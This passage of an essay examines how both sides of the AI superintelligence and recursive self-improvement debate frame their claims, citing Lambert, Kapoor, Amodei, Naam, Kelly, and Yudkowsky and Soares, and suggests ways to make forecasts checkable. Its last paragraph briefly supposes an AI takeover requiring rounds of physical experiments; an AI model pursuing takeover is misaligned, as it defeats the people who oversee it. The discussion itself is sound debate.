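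Proponents benefit in much the same way. The claim that machines could eventually far outdo people is fairly easy to defend. Emergency measures are justified only if there is a good chance that this will happen soon, and an audience that has just accepted "eventually" may not notice the difference. A constraint that is "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem" could still cause a delay of a week or of ten years. If the danger doesn't arrive on schedule, a proponent can call the forecast early instead of wrong. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast, and he thinks the step from recent incidents to human extinction "feels very religious".

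Both sides also argue against a more extreme position than their opponents hold. *Think Twice* defends the value of faster minds against Kelly, who had already granted it. Kapoor and colleagues describe a camp that believes superintelligence will overcome all bottlenecks, and they cite the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, with a link to Amodei's essay. In that essay, Amodei explains at length why experiments, hardware and people would slow AI down.

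Naam makes his claims easier to check by giving a figure for how much stronger the feedback loop would have to become, listing measurements to watch, and making predictions about newly released data from Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares could estimate how many rounds of physical experiments a takeover would need, and Kelly could say how many rounds he thinks would take longer than his readers will live.
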